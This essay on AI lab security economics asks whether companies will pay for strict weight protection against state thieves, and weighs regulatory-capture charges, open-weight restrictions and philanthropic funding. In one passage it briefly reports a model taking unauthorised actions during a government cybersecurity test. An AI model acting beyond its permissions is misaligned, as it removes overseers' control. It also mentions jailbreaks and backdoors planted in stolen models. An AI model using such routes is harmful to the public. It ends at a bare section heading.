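Even if strict security is worthwhile, donors and campaigners may not need to push for it, because AI companies have their own reasons to protect their models. If those reasons are strong enough, security is less neglected than it looks and outside effort adds little. The strength of those reasons depends largely on who the thief is. A company loses a lot when a criminal or competitor copies its work, so it will pay to prevent that. It loses much less when a spy agency steals a model and keeps quiet, even though that theft may be far more dangerous for the rest of the world.

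### What a company has to lose

A lab pays to train a model and earns the money back by selling access to it. If someone publishes the weights, any cloud provider can sell the same model without having paid for the training. Labs therefore have good reason to hire security staff. In 2022, Anthropic's security team had two part-time employees, including Ladish. By February 2024, it had a few dozen people and expected to double soon, according to his talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*.

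Labs have since begun hiring people who know how foreign spies work. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and made an FBI veteran its head of corporate security. A former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American electronic spying and code-breaking, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff. Before its stock market listing in November 2026, it told investors that people with false identities had been applying to work there. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

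These steps show that the labs take espionage seriously, but not how much they spend to prevent it. Hiring an FBI veteran and installing turnstiles cost far less than building an isolated data centre.

Some customers also want strong security. Nevo notes that the value of AI-related US federal contracts rose by almost 1,200% in the year to August 2023, reaching $4.6 billion. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices on AI Lab Watch, expects SL5 to make a lab less competitive overall, but allows that it might make the lab the US government's preferred supplier. Business customers probably care more about keeping their own data private. A bank that sends documents to a model has little reason to care whether a foreign government has a copy of the weights. Secure logins and access logs protect both the documents and the weights, but the bank gains little from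 the costly isolation that SL4 and SL5 require.

Companies compete for staff as well as customers. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. He says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice once a few candidates have mentioned it, and calls this a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that some candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic. This pressure also works best for practices that candidates can see. An applicant can read a lab's published risk reports, but can't easily judge whether the lab could stop a state attacker.

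### Who bears the harm

Nevo gives two reasons to expect companies to spend too little on security. One is that a theft has externalities, meaning harms to people other than the company whose decision caused them. For example, if a foreign government plants backdoors in a model to use during a war, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime.

Events in December 2026 provided a more immediate example. Faisal reports that the NSA warned of a "significant threat" to encryption from discoveries that leading AI companies had made but not published. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had both developed software that could break some of the encryption protecting banks, communications and national security information. The NSA says that foreign adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read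 once they can. If one of them stole a lab's discovery, the damage would fall mainly on the people and governments whose secrets it exposed, and the lab might not lose any customers.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a security measure costs $1 billion a year and lowers the yearly chance of a theft by 5 percentage points. It is worth buying if

*0.05 × loss from a theft > $1 billion*

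so the loss must be more than $20 billion. If the company would lose $10 billion, the measure saves it an average of $500 million a year, half of what it costs. A company that cares only about profit will refuse. If society as a whole would lose $100 billion, the same measure prevents an average of $5 billion of harm a year, five times its cost.

These figures are invented, and a company's actual loss would depend on what the thief did with the model. The company might lose far more than $10 billion if the thief published the weights, but far less if the thief was an intelligence agency that kept the model for itself. SL4 and SL5 are hard to justify on commercial grounds because the thefts they are designed to prevent may cost the company the least.

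The same problem exists among a lab's suppliers. In the 2024 talk, Ladish described how China stole many of the plans for the American F-35 fighter by breaking into less secure companies that worked on it, then using that access to reach others. The plane's intellectual property had cost more than $50 billion, so the US government had a strong reason to protect it, but each contractor stood to lose only a small part of that amount. A frontier lab's suppliers would likewise bear little of the harm from a stolen model. A lab can write security requirements into its contracts, but it then has to check that its suppliers meet them.

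Lawsuits could in principle make a company pay for more of the harm. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that AI companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but that liability alone can't ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees, because "the incentives do not line up". Liability is especially hard to apply to theft, because if the thief keeps it secret, the victims may never know whom to sue. If they find out, a court might decide that the lab took reasonable care because its security matched its competitors'. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent the largest disasters.

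### The cost of acting alone

Nevo's other reason is competition. Strict security is expensive and slows down work. Ladish guessed in 2024 that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. A lab that spent that much would fall behind rivals that put the money into research.

Competition can keep companies from buying security that would otherwise save them money. Suppose a theft would cost each of two labs, A and B, $30 billion. The measure from the earlier example now saves each lab an average of $1.5 billion a year, which is more than its $1 billion cost. But it also slows research, so a lab that adopts it alone loses $2 billion a year in profit to the other. The table shows how much A gains or loses each year.

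| | B adopts the measure | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts the measure | Gains $0.5 billion | Loses $1.5 billion |
| A does not | Gains $2 billion | No change |

Whether or not B adopts the measure, A does better without it, and the same is true for B. So neither adopts it, although each would be $500 million a year better off if both did.

An enforceable agreement between the labs would solve this problem, but not the problem of externalities. If a theft would cost each lab only $10 billion, each would lose $500 million a year by adopting the measure, even if the other did too, so neither would want the agreement, however much the rest of the world would benefit. Somebody else would then have to pay for the measure or require it.

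Acting alone also does less good because a state may need to steal only one frontier model. Suppose two labs have equally capable models and each has a 50% chance of having its weights stolen. If the chances are independent, the state has a 75% chance of getting at least one model. That falls to 55% if one lab cuts its risk to 10%, and to 19% if both do. The benefit of acting alone is probably even smaller, since a state that found one lab hard to steal from would put more effort into the other.

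Labs would also find an agreement hard to enforce. Stein-Perlman points out that companies' security is opaque, so each lab can reasonably suspect the others of cutting corners. In the two-lab example, A would earn an extra $1.5 billion a year by secretly dropping the measure while B kept it. The threat that B would drop its own protections in response might deter A, but only if B could see what A had done.

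The labs' safety policies have this difficulty too. OpenAI's 2025 policy let it weaken its safeguards if a rival developed a dangerous system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI had to confirm rigorously that this had happened, announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions could work for safeguards that outsiders can test, such as a model's refusals, but they would be very hard to apply to weight security because OpenAI can't inspect a rival's network.

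Opacity also weakens customers' demand for security. A customer who can't tell whether a lab is at SL3 or SL4 has little reason to pay extra for SL4.

Outside evaluators might help. Amodei wants every frontier lab to give evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so that the evaluators could check that the lab's controls work as it describes. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. If all the labs did, the evaluators could confirm that each was keeping its promises without publishing its weaknesses. But evaluators at one lab can't tell that lab what its rivals are doing.

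### Copying that costs revenue

If companies protect themselves mainly against their own losses, we would expect them to act faster against distillation than against spies. A competitor that distills a lab's model can sell a cheaper one to the same customers, so the lab itself loses revenue. An ordinary customer account may be enough to distill the model, without any break-in.

Events so far broadly fit this prediction. By August 2026, labs were restricting distillation and the use of false customer accounts. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that AI companies based in China were distilling American frontier models, as Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. Protection against state attackers lagged, as Anthropic conceded in its August risk report.

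However, labs might have dealt with distillation first because it was easier, rather than because of lost revenue. Distillation leaves evidence in a lab's customer records, and the lab can close a suspicious account the same day. Stopping a state from stealing weights is much slower and more disruptive. The three agencies also had no revenue to protect. They presumably acted because distillation helps China catch up, and theft of weights would do that too.

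According to Mehta, Neuberger thinks the labs spend less on security than their own warnings imply they should, and told the Financial Times that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Neuberger once led intelligence operations at the NSA and knows what a state can do, but this is one expert's judgement of budgets that outsiders mostly can't see.

A lab's warnings could be sincere even if its spending doesn't match them. Its chief executive could believe that a theft would cost the world $100 billion and still expect the company to bear only $10 billion of that. Basing spending on the smaller figure would be normal business practice, so more warnings from the labs won't necessarily lead to more spending.

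### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model is the best recent evidence that a company will sometimes go further. The company moved pretraining, the first stage of building a model, from November 2026 to January 2027. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the main purpose was to improve the new model's alignment and the security of its weights. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

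Anthropic says that no security or safety incident prompted the delay, which makes it different from earlier pauses. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in July. In one, a model took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test. Anthropic was reacting to what its own models had done, as OpenAI was when it paused some training for two weeks in August. Anthropic's November delay was partly meant to prevent a theft, and no such theft is known to have happened.

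How much Anthropic gave up is less clear. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The commercial cost could still be large if Anthropic releases its next model six weeks late.

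What we can infer about Anthropic's incentives from the delay depends on that cost. Suppose the delay costs the company $1.4 billion in profit, and half of that is for better security. If the improvement lowers the chance of a theft by 5 points for one year, Anthropic is acting as though a theft would cost it at least $14 billion. But if the delay costs only $100 million, the same reasoning gives just $1 billion. A company that didn't care about the wider harm might easily value its weights at that much. Without knowing the real cost, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic paid to protect the public or only itself.

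Some readers also doubted that the delay was a sacrifice. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining another model and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover to keep racing, someone inside would probably expose it. Outsiders can't check whether the delay was a sacrifice either, because they don't know what Anthropic would otherwise have trained in those weeks.

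The delay may also have brought commercial benefits. If a reputation for caution attracts good researchers, as Amodei believes, Anthropic recovers some of the cost through hiring. This would support the view that markets can reward security, but it would make the delay weaker evidence of self-sacrifice. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz gives a more mixed assessment, saying that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. Either way, the record of one company with an unusual mission is a poor guide to what its competitors will do.

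Even a costly six-week delay is also much shorter than the delay SL5 would cause. If strict isolation slowed a lab's research by a quarter, the lab would lose 13 weeks of progress every year. In six weeks, a lab could remove some people's access, fix known flaws and improve monitoring, but it couldn't build a secure data centre.

### Which levels will companies pay for?

In February 2024, Ladish predicted that incentives might get labs to SL3, and perhaps some to SL4, but were very unlikely to get any to SL5. Ladish guessed that most labs were then between SL2 and SL3. The reviews reported in December 2026 rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. On these estimates, the two labs moved up by less than one level in nearly three years, although their models had become far more valuable. The comparison is rough because the estimates come from different people using different evidence,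 and because AI has strengthened attackers since 2024.

The table shows why progress might stall around SL3. The costs and reductions are invented, except for the cost of SL5, which follows Ladish's guess for a lab with a budget of $24 billion a year.

| Step | Extra cost per year | Cut in yearly chance of theft | Worth buying if a theft would cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 to SL3 | $0.2 billion | 10 points | $2 billion |
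| SL3 to SL4 | $2 billion | 10 points | $20 billion |
| SL4 to SL5 | $8 billion | 10 points | $80 billion |

A company that would lose $10 billion from a theft would pay for SL3 but not for SL4 or SL5. If the theft would cost society $100 billion, all three steps are worth paying for. The table leaves out the sales a lab would lose by acting alone, which would make SL4 and SL5 even less attractive to a company.

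Commercial incentives are probably enough for SL1, SL2 and most of SL3. The attackers at these levels include criminals, industrial spies and disgruntled employees, who can do a company direct financial harm, and the protections are affordable. Outside pressure might help labs finish SL3 sooner, but they have the money and the motive to do it themselves. A company would get only part of the benefit of SL4, though it might pay for SL4 if it expected large government contracts or a very costly theft, or if its competitors had to pay too. Commercial incentives fall far short of SL5, and the security that companies buy for their own reasons doesn't suggest that they will eventually pay for SL5.

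Those incentives could become stronger. Once AI does most AI research, a foreign developer that steals a model might use it to overtake the lab that built it, so the lab would have much more to lose from a theft by a state. The company in the table would start paying for SL4 if its expected loss rose from $10 billion to $30 billion, and for SL5 as well if it rose above $80 billion.

A company under pressure from competitors has little reason to start the years of preparation SL5 requires until the threat to its own business is clear, and by then it may be too late to build SL5. This makes early preparation for SL5 more neglected than security as a whole. A company might buy a finished design or a tested piece of secure hardware in 2029, but somebody has to pay to develop it in 2026 and 2027, when no lab can yet profit from it.

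## Does security advocacy serve incumbents and closed models?

If companies won't pay for SL4 or SL5 themselves, a government would have to require or fund it, and either policy could change who competes in AI. Critics think the largest labs would benefit in three ways. Costly rules could shut out smaller developers, talk of theft could become an excuse to restrict open-weight models, and locked-down labs could gain power while escaping outside scrutiny. Critics often group these charges under the term "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. The charges need separate answers, because a rule that spares small developers could still restrict open weights or hide a lab's work from the public.

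### Could smaller developers afford the rules?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, makes the best-known version of the cost argument. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks called Amodei's November plan for AI legislation obvious "regulatory capture". The plan includes risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside labs. Sacks objected that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and don't suit the many small custom models businesses now use.

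Sacks was attacking the whole plan, but his argument applies especially well to security, because an isolated network costs much the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. The table uses the invented costs from the earlier example, where moving from SL2 to SL3 costs $0.2 billion a year and moving to SL4 costs another $2 billion.

| Developer's yearly revenue | Cost of SL3 as a share of revenue | Cost of SL3 and SL4 together |
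|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 1% | 11% |
| $2 billion | 10% | 110% |
| $500 million | 40% | 440% |

On these figures, a large lab might support a rule that cost it $2.2 billion a year, because the same rule would bankrupt a smaller rival. So a company can't refute the charge of regulatory capture just by pointing out that it would have to obey the rule too.

The usual reply is to exempt small developers. The Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would exempt universities and new startups. Its proposed duties apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (individual calculations) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

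In October, Sacks objected to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft treated models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems. Sacks thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but he said the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

A fixed computing threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Then 10²⁵ calculations take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same training run will cost $3.5 million four years later. A law that relied on a 10²⁵ threshold alone would soon cover ordinary startups, as Sacks fears. Adding Anthropic's revenue or spending test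 would protect most of them, although a large software company could still face frontier rules because of one modest model.

Exemptions based on size also weaken security. A state that wants a frontier model needs to steal from only one developer, and it would naturally choose a small one with a strong model and weak security. The cost of SL4 is therefore a good reason not to impose it on everyone, but a weaker reason to excuse a small developer whose model is as dangerous as those of the leading developers.

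### From stopping theft to restricting open weights

VandeHei and Allen note that a common reply to Sacks is that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download and customise them. Lab security does not reduce that danger because the weights are already public. The reply shifts the argument from guarding secret models to restricting published ones, which is what defenders of open weights fear.

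They had in mind the response to Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the American frontier that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) describes that response. On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. Within hours the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions for distillation that amounted to stealing intellectual property. A Moonshot executive denied the accusation and credited the model's original architecture.

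Two days later, a group of companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). They argued that open weights lower costs, let customers keep control of their data and give defenders tools as capable as the ones attackers have. They admitted that nobody can recall published weights, but asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defended distillation as a normal technique, but accepted that the law should deal with unlawful copying.

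Many of the signatories stood to gain. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia and Microsoft led the coalition. Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on. In March it announced plans to spend $26 billion over five years developing such models, according to 吕 (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Microsoft rents out computing power to run these models. The investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back startups that can't afford to train large models of their own.

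The article attributed the absence of OpenAI and Anthropic to their planned stock market listings, since both companies' valuations depended on charging for closed models. But OpenAI and Google signed the letter within days. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that this left Anthropic as the only frontier lab to decline, although all three depend on the same business model. Commercial interest alone therefore doesn't explain who signed. Signing also doesn't prove much about a company's intentions, because the letter didn't commit anyone to publishing anything. It had more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

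Stout makes the capture argument most directly, arguing that a ban on open-weight models would give a few American companies a legally protected advantage and a strong incentive to lobby to keep it. Stout also thinks a ban would reward poor security. If a lab lets rivals distill its model through fake accounts, and the government responds by restricting the rivals' models, the lab escapes the competitive consequences of its own failure. Stout still supports lab security, and would rather have labs strengthen their own defences and police access to their models than have the government restrict open weights.

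Muffett, in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, rejects both. Muffett compares weights to the source code of Unix, an operating system that AT&T licensed to universities under strict terms. Academics copied the code anyway, and the free alternative Linux eventually displaced most commercial versions. Muffett concludes that companies should compete by publishing widely and innovating faster, and that those relying on politicians to protect their lead will lose it. This may be good commercial advice, but a leaked copy of Unix mainly threatened AT&T's sales. The comparison doesn't address the danger that a stolen model could help someone attack a hospital or make a weapon.

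Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that in November the chairmen of two US House committees compared Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American networks adopted because it was cheap and later had to remove at great expense. The chairmen recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

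Their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to abilities extracted from American models. Yet its first group of recommendations is to build an American alternative that companies can download. Closed-model companies would have little reason to welcome that, since a good American open-weight model would compete with them too. The chairmen objected to China's influence, and their proposals would restrict some open models while promoting others.

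IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) shows how such restrictions would affect users. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, which the committees said substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. DoorDash, which also signed the July letter, had deployed 25 Chinese model families and thought replacing one of them could take six months. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers anything. A ban would burden such companies without making it harder to steal from any American lab.

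### Guarding one model without banning another

Protecting unpublished weights does not require banning published ones, and it leaves developers to decide whether and when to release a model. A developer can guard its strongest model and publish a weaker one. Even a company that plans to publish a model has good reason to protect it until safety tests are finished, and to keep saboteurs away from its training data.

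The two policies are still connected, because both limit who holds a dangerous model. A terrorist could get help with a pathogen from either a stolen model or a downloaded one. In the earlier formula for the value of security, *c* was the chance that careless actors would get equal capability without stealing it. With *c* at 0.7, halving the chance of theft gained 0.72. If restrictions on open weights cut *c* to 0.3, the same improvement in security would gain 1.68. Critics are therefore right that people who have worked to secure the labs have a reason to want fewer powerful open-weight models.

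But many proposed restrictions would barely change *c*. If American businesses had to stop using Kimi or Qwen, criminals could still download the weights online. Amodei wrote for Anthropic in July that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A rule against publishing American weights would do little more to prevent misuse while Chinese developers kept releasing models of similar ability.

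Testing before release would be more useful if it applied everywhere. Amodei wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and accepts that they would work only if China took part. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers of openness based on how well a developer can show that a model is safe. It points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A common standard would fix that inconsistency, but it would affect open-weight developers most, because they can't monitor users or withdraw a model after a mistake.

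Amodei and the letter's signatories mainly disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei doubts that it does in biology, where attacks could outpace vaccines. The signatories' strongest examples come from software, where many people can find and fix the same flaw. Both could be right, in which case a sensible rule would restrict models that are good at biology more than models that are good at finding bugs.

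### Do incumbents ask for rules on themselves?

One way to test the charge of regulatory capture is to check whether the leading labs support binding duties on themselves or only measures against competitors. Anthropic is the best case because it has published detailed proposals and faces the charge most often. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports accusations that the company wanted to shield its closed-model business, and Amodei's rejection of them. The table compares Anthropic's stated positions with who would bear the burden of each.

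| Measure | Anthropic's position | Who would bear most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Security duties for large developers | Supports | Anthropic and other large labs, especially the smaller ones among them |
| Safety tests for all highly capable models | Supports | All frontier developers, with extra difficulty for open-weight ones |
| Action against industrial-scale distillation | Supports | Competitors that copy its models |
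| Limits on chip sales to China | Supports | Chinese developers and American chip sellers |
| Ban on open-weight models | Opposes | Open-weight developers and their users |

Anthropic's record is mixed. Two of the measures it supports would mainly restrain competitors, though each also has a security purpose. But it also proposed security duties that would bind Anthropic itself, and did so a month before the fight over Kimi K3. Large developers would have to protect their weights, methods and training systems against outsiders and insiders, and test their defences regularly. They would also have to tell a government agency what kinds of weakness they found and report any theft of weights within 15 days.

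Anthropic also rejects some protections that a company seeking regulatory capture might want. Under its framework, obeying federal rules would not give a developer immunity from lawsuits, and states could keep their own laws unless Congress passed something at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures. These terms would leave Anthropic exposed to more regulation than it would face under a weak federal law that replaced state laws.

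Anthropic's framework asks for protection "scaled to the consequences of compromise" but doesn't say which attackers a lab must stop, the detail that would add most to labs' spending. Its civil penalties cover skipped evaluations, missing safety frameworks, unreported incidents and false statements, but none is specifically for weak security. A lab at SL3 could describe its defences honestly, report its test results and arguably comply, while remaining vulnerable to a state attacker. The framework is good evidence that Anthropic will accept scrutiny of its security, but weaker evidence that it wants a law requiring it to reach SL4.

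The other leading labs offer less evidence for the test. VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become, and that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed a proposed global pact on human control. Neither statement includes a specific duty to protect weights. The labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but no new law had followed by early December, and a company risks little by asking for regulation if it expects Congress to do nothing.

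Some critics of the labs still want AI regulated. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, considers it foolish to say that AI needs no rules but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. That is a sensible response to the mixed evidence, because a legislator can use a lab's technical knowledge of how weights get stolen without letting the lab choose the thresholds, penalties or exemptions.

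### Power and secrecy inside locked-down labs

The signatories of the July letter also warn that relying on a few closed models leaves "critical technology in the hands of a few providers". Strict security could concentrate power further, because it reduces the number of people who can see what a model does and gives companies a respectable reason to withhold information. Anthropic's framework would let developers redact details that could compromise model security or national security. Developers need that right, but they could abuse it to hide embarrassing test results.

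Amodei has admitted that in Anthropic's long reports on its own models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Security makes that choice harder to challenge. A journalist or academic who suspects an important omission can't inspect an isolated network, and an employee who wants to reveal it may face tighter monitoring.

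Weak security is a poor remedy for concentrated power. If a state secretly steals a model, its spy agency gains some of the lab's power while the public learns nothing. Publishing the weights spreads power more widely, but only among people who can afford to run them. A company with a million chips can do far more than a university with a hundred, even if both have the same model. People who fear concentrated power should therefore care about who controls computing power as well as who holds the weights.

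Another problem with government help on security is that a government that guards a model may also gain control over who uses it. In 2026 the US government used its export-control powers to restrict Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos after concerns about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which customers were American, so it had to restrict access for everyone. If officials also protected the labs' data centres and checked their staff, they would have even more ways to intervene.

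Some people go further and suggest merging the leading labs into one national project, partly because one project should be easier to protect than several. A merger would concentrate power more than any security rule, and its security benefit is uncertain. Suppose three labs with 100 staff each become a project with 1,000, because the government wants to move faster. If all of them had access to the weights, the chance of at least one spy would rise from about 26% to 63% at the earlier one-in-1,000 odds. A merged project of the original size would have fewer separate systems to defend, but it would also be an obvious target, and rivals might attack it sooner and harder. People can therefore support strong lab security without supporting a national project.

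### Rules that would be harder to exploit

A security law could base its requirements on what a model can do, so that even a large company would have no obligations if its model were harmless. But, as with the labs' own thresholds, a developer may learn that its model needs protection too late to build a secure facility. The law could use planned computing and spending as an early sign that a developer should prepare, then use tests of the finished model to determine how much protection it needs. The law firm Mishcon de Reya also wants rules to focus on capability rather than on openness alone. It considers Anthropic's worries about hacking credible but warns that restricting access may favour large companies.

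The same law could treat open-weight developers fairly by requiring them to guard a dangerous model only until they publish it. A separate decision, based on safety tests, would determine whether they may publish. This separation would stop a government from presenting a restriction on competition as a measure against theft.

Public money could reduce the burden on smaller developers. Suppose a government built a shared facility that provided SL4 protection for $2 billion a year, and five developers split the cost equally. Each would pay $400 million, which is still 80% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million. For that company to survive, the government would have to charge according to revenue or pay most of the cost itself. A shared facility would also put several labs' best models in one place, which would attract spies and give the government great power over its tenants.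 Separate locked areas and a legal right for developers to leave would limit both problems but not remove them.

Outside auditors are the most direct answer to secrecy. Under Anthropic's framework, auditors with no financial interest in a lab would see its unredacted risk reports and test its best models. They would publish a review covering whether the redactions were justified, and the lab generally couldn't stop them from criticising it. To keep labs from picking lenient auditors, a government agency could rate the auditors and assign the best ones at random, and a common fund could pay for their work.

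However, the framework doesn't explicitly ask these evaluators to judge security. Detailed security documents would go to the government agency on request. If the evaluators also judged security, the public would know whether a lab had reached SL3 or only claimed to.

The auditors could also work for the government. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on another proposed framework, suggests that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier labs. Officials don't depend on labs for fees, but they may have their own reasons to favour a company that supplies the military. If private and government auditors both examined the same lab, it would be harder for either the company or the government to hide a problem, but spies would have more people to recruit. Anthropic's framework would therefore require evaluators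 to protect whatever access they receive, and a small auditing group may also need public money to do that.

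## What has philanthropy paid for in lab security?

Philanthropists can pay for work that companies have little commercial reason to do, such as designing SL5 facilities years before any lab wants one. AI safety funders gave roughly $550 million in 2025, but probably only 1% to 4% of that went to lab security. That share paid for research, a draft standard and training, which protect a model only if a lab uses them.

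### How much AI safety money goes to security?

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz through their foundation, Good Ventures. Longview Philanthropy, the second largest, mainly advises wealthy donors. The table gives rough estimates of what the main funders spent on AI safety in 2025 and might spend in 2026.

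| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1,000m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Six smaller funders | $29m | At least $50m |
| Total | $554m | About $1,800m |

These totals count some money twice, because funders sometimes give through one another, and they leave out Coefficient's unpublished grants. The Longview forecast is double what Longview gave in the first half of 2026. Even so, AI safety giving seems to be growing very fast from a small base. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to climate work in 2023 as to AI safety in 2024.

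The share that goes to lab security is much harder to work out. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"* lists ten grants from June 2025, totaling $16.3 million. Only one is clearly about protecting AI systems: $223,134, or 1.4% of the money, for a cybersecurity bootcamp run by the AI company Conjecture. But the list also includes $8.3 million for an AI Security and Stability Program at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. If all of that money also counts as lab security, the share rises to 52%.

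People in Washington now often say "AI security" when they mean AI safety in general, so the programme's name doesn't show whether it funds lab security. Chaver notes this change in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* but keeps the older meaning, protecting information systems from unauthorised use. Chaver works at Coefficient but was not writing on its behalf.

One way to estimate the total is to add up the grants that might count. The low and high figures below are guesses about how much of each grant went to lab security.

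| Spending in 2025 | Published sum | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS programme | $8.3m | $0 | $8.3m |
| Gift to RAND | $2.5m | $0 | $2.5m |
| Foresight Institute grants | About $5m | $0.5m | $2m |
| Conjecture bootcamp | $0.2m | $0.2m | $0.2m |
| SL5 Task Force | None | $1m | $3m |
| Total | | $1.7m | $16m |

The Foresight figure comes from Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* for security technologies, which puts its total funding at $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year. The estimate for the SL5 Task Force, the group behind the draft SL5 standard, is based on a cost of about $300,000 a year for each of the six people on its team page, with a wide margin either way.

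Another way to estimate spending is to count people. Chaver estimates that about 120 people have done significant work on a shortlist of five problems, equivalent to 40 to 60 people working full time. At $300,000 per full-time worker, they would cost $12 million to $18 million a year. But the shortlist goes beyond lab security to include AI control and ways to verify how computing power is used, and companies employ some of these people.

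Together, the two methods suggest that philanthropists spent between $5 million and $20 million on lab security in 2025. Unpublished grants could make the true figure higher. On this estimate, an extra $1 million would increase philanthropic spending on lab security by 5% to 20%, compared with about 0.2% for AI safety as a whole. Lab security therefore looks very neglected, but only for work that labs don't already fund themselves.

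### Research at RAND

Open Philanthropy gave RAND six gifts totalling $32 million between April 2023 and May 2025. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decided how to spend them. The first was $5.5 million, which Open Philanthropy says went to a technology policy training programme and a research fund for policymakers. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October 2023. Matheny divided this among the same kinds of work, as well as RAND's graduate school and a new centre for research on China.

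The next two gifts were similar. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* lists $2.5 million for training and research, and Open Philanthropy lists $5 million for emerging technology initiatives. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* describes a $6 million gift from August 2024, which Matheny gave to the centre of that name. The last gift was $2.5 million, listed in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*, and he split it in much the same way as the October 2023 gift.

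None of these descriptions mentions model weights, but some of the money must have gone to weight security, because Coefficient says it supported RAND and CNAS to explore subjects including "comprehensive threat modeling for model weight security". The research funds and the $6 million gift are the most likely sources. Much of the $32 million clearly paid for policy training and the study of China, so counting all of it as security spending would be a large overestimate.

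RAND's other income makes the money even harder to trace. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million in the 2025 financial year, mostly from the US government, including $59.2 million from contributions. RAND's donors included Longview, which gave without restrictions, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gave for a specific purpose. An unrestricted gift can pay for security research directly, or cover other costs and free up money for it.

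### The SL5 Task Force

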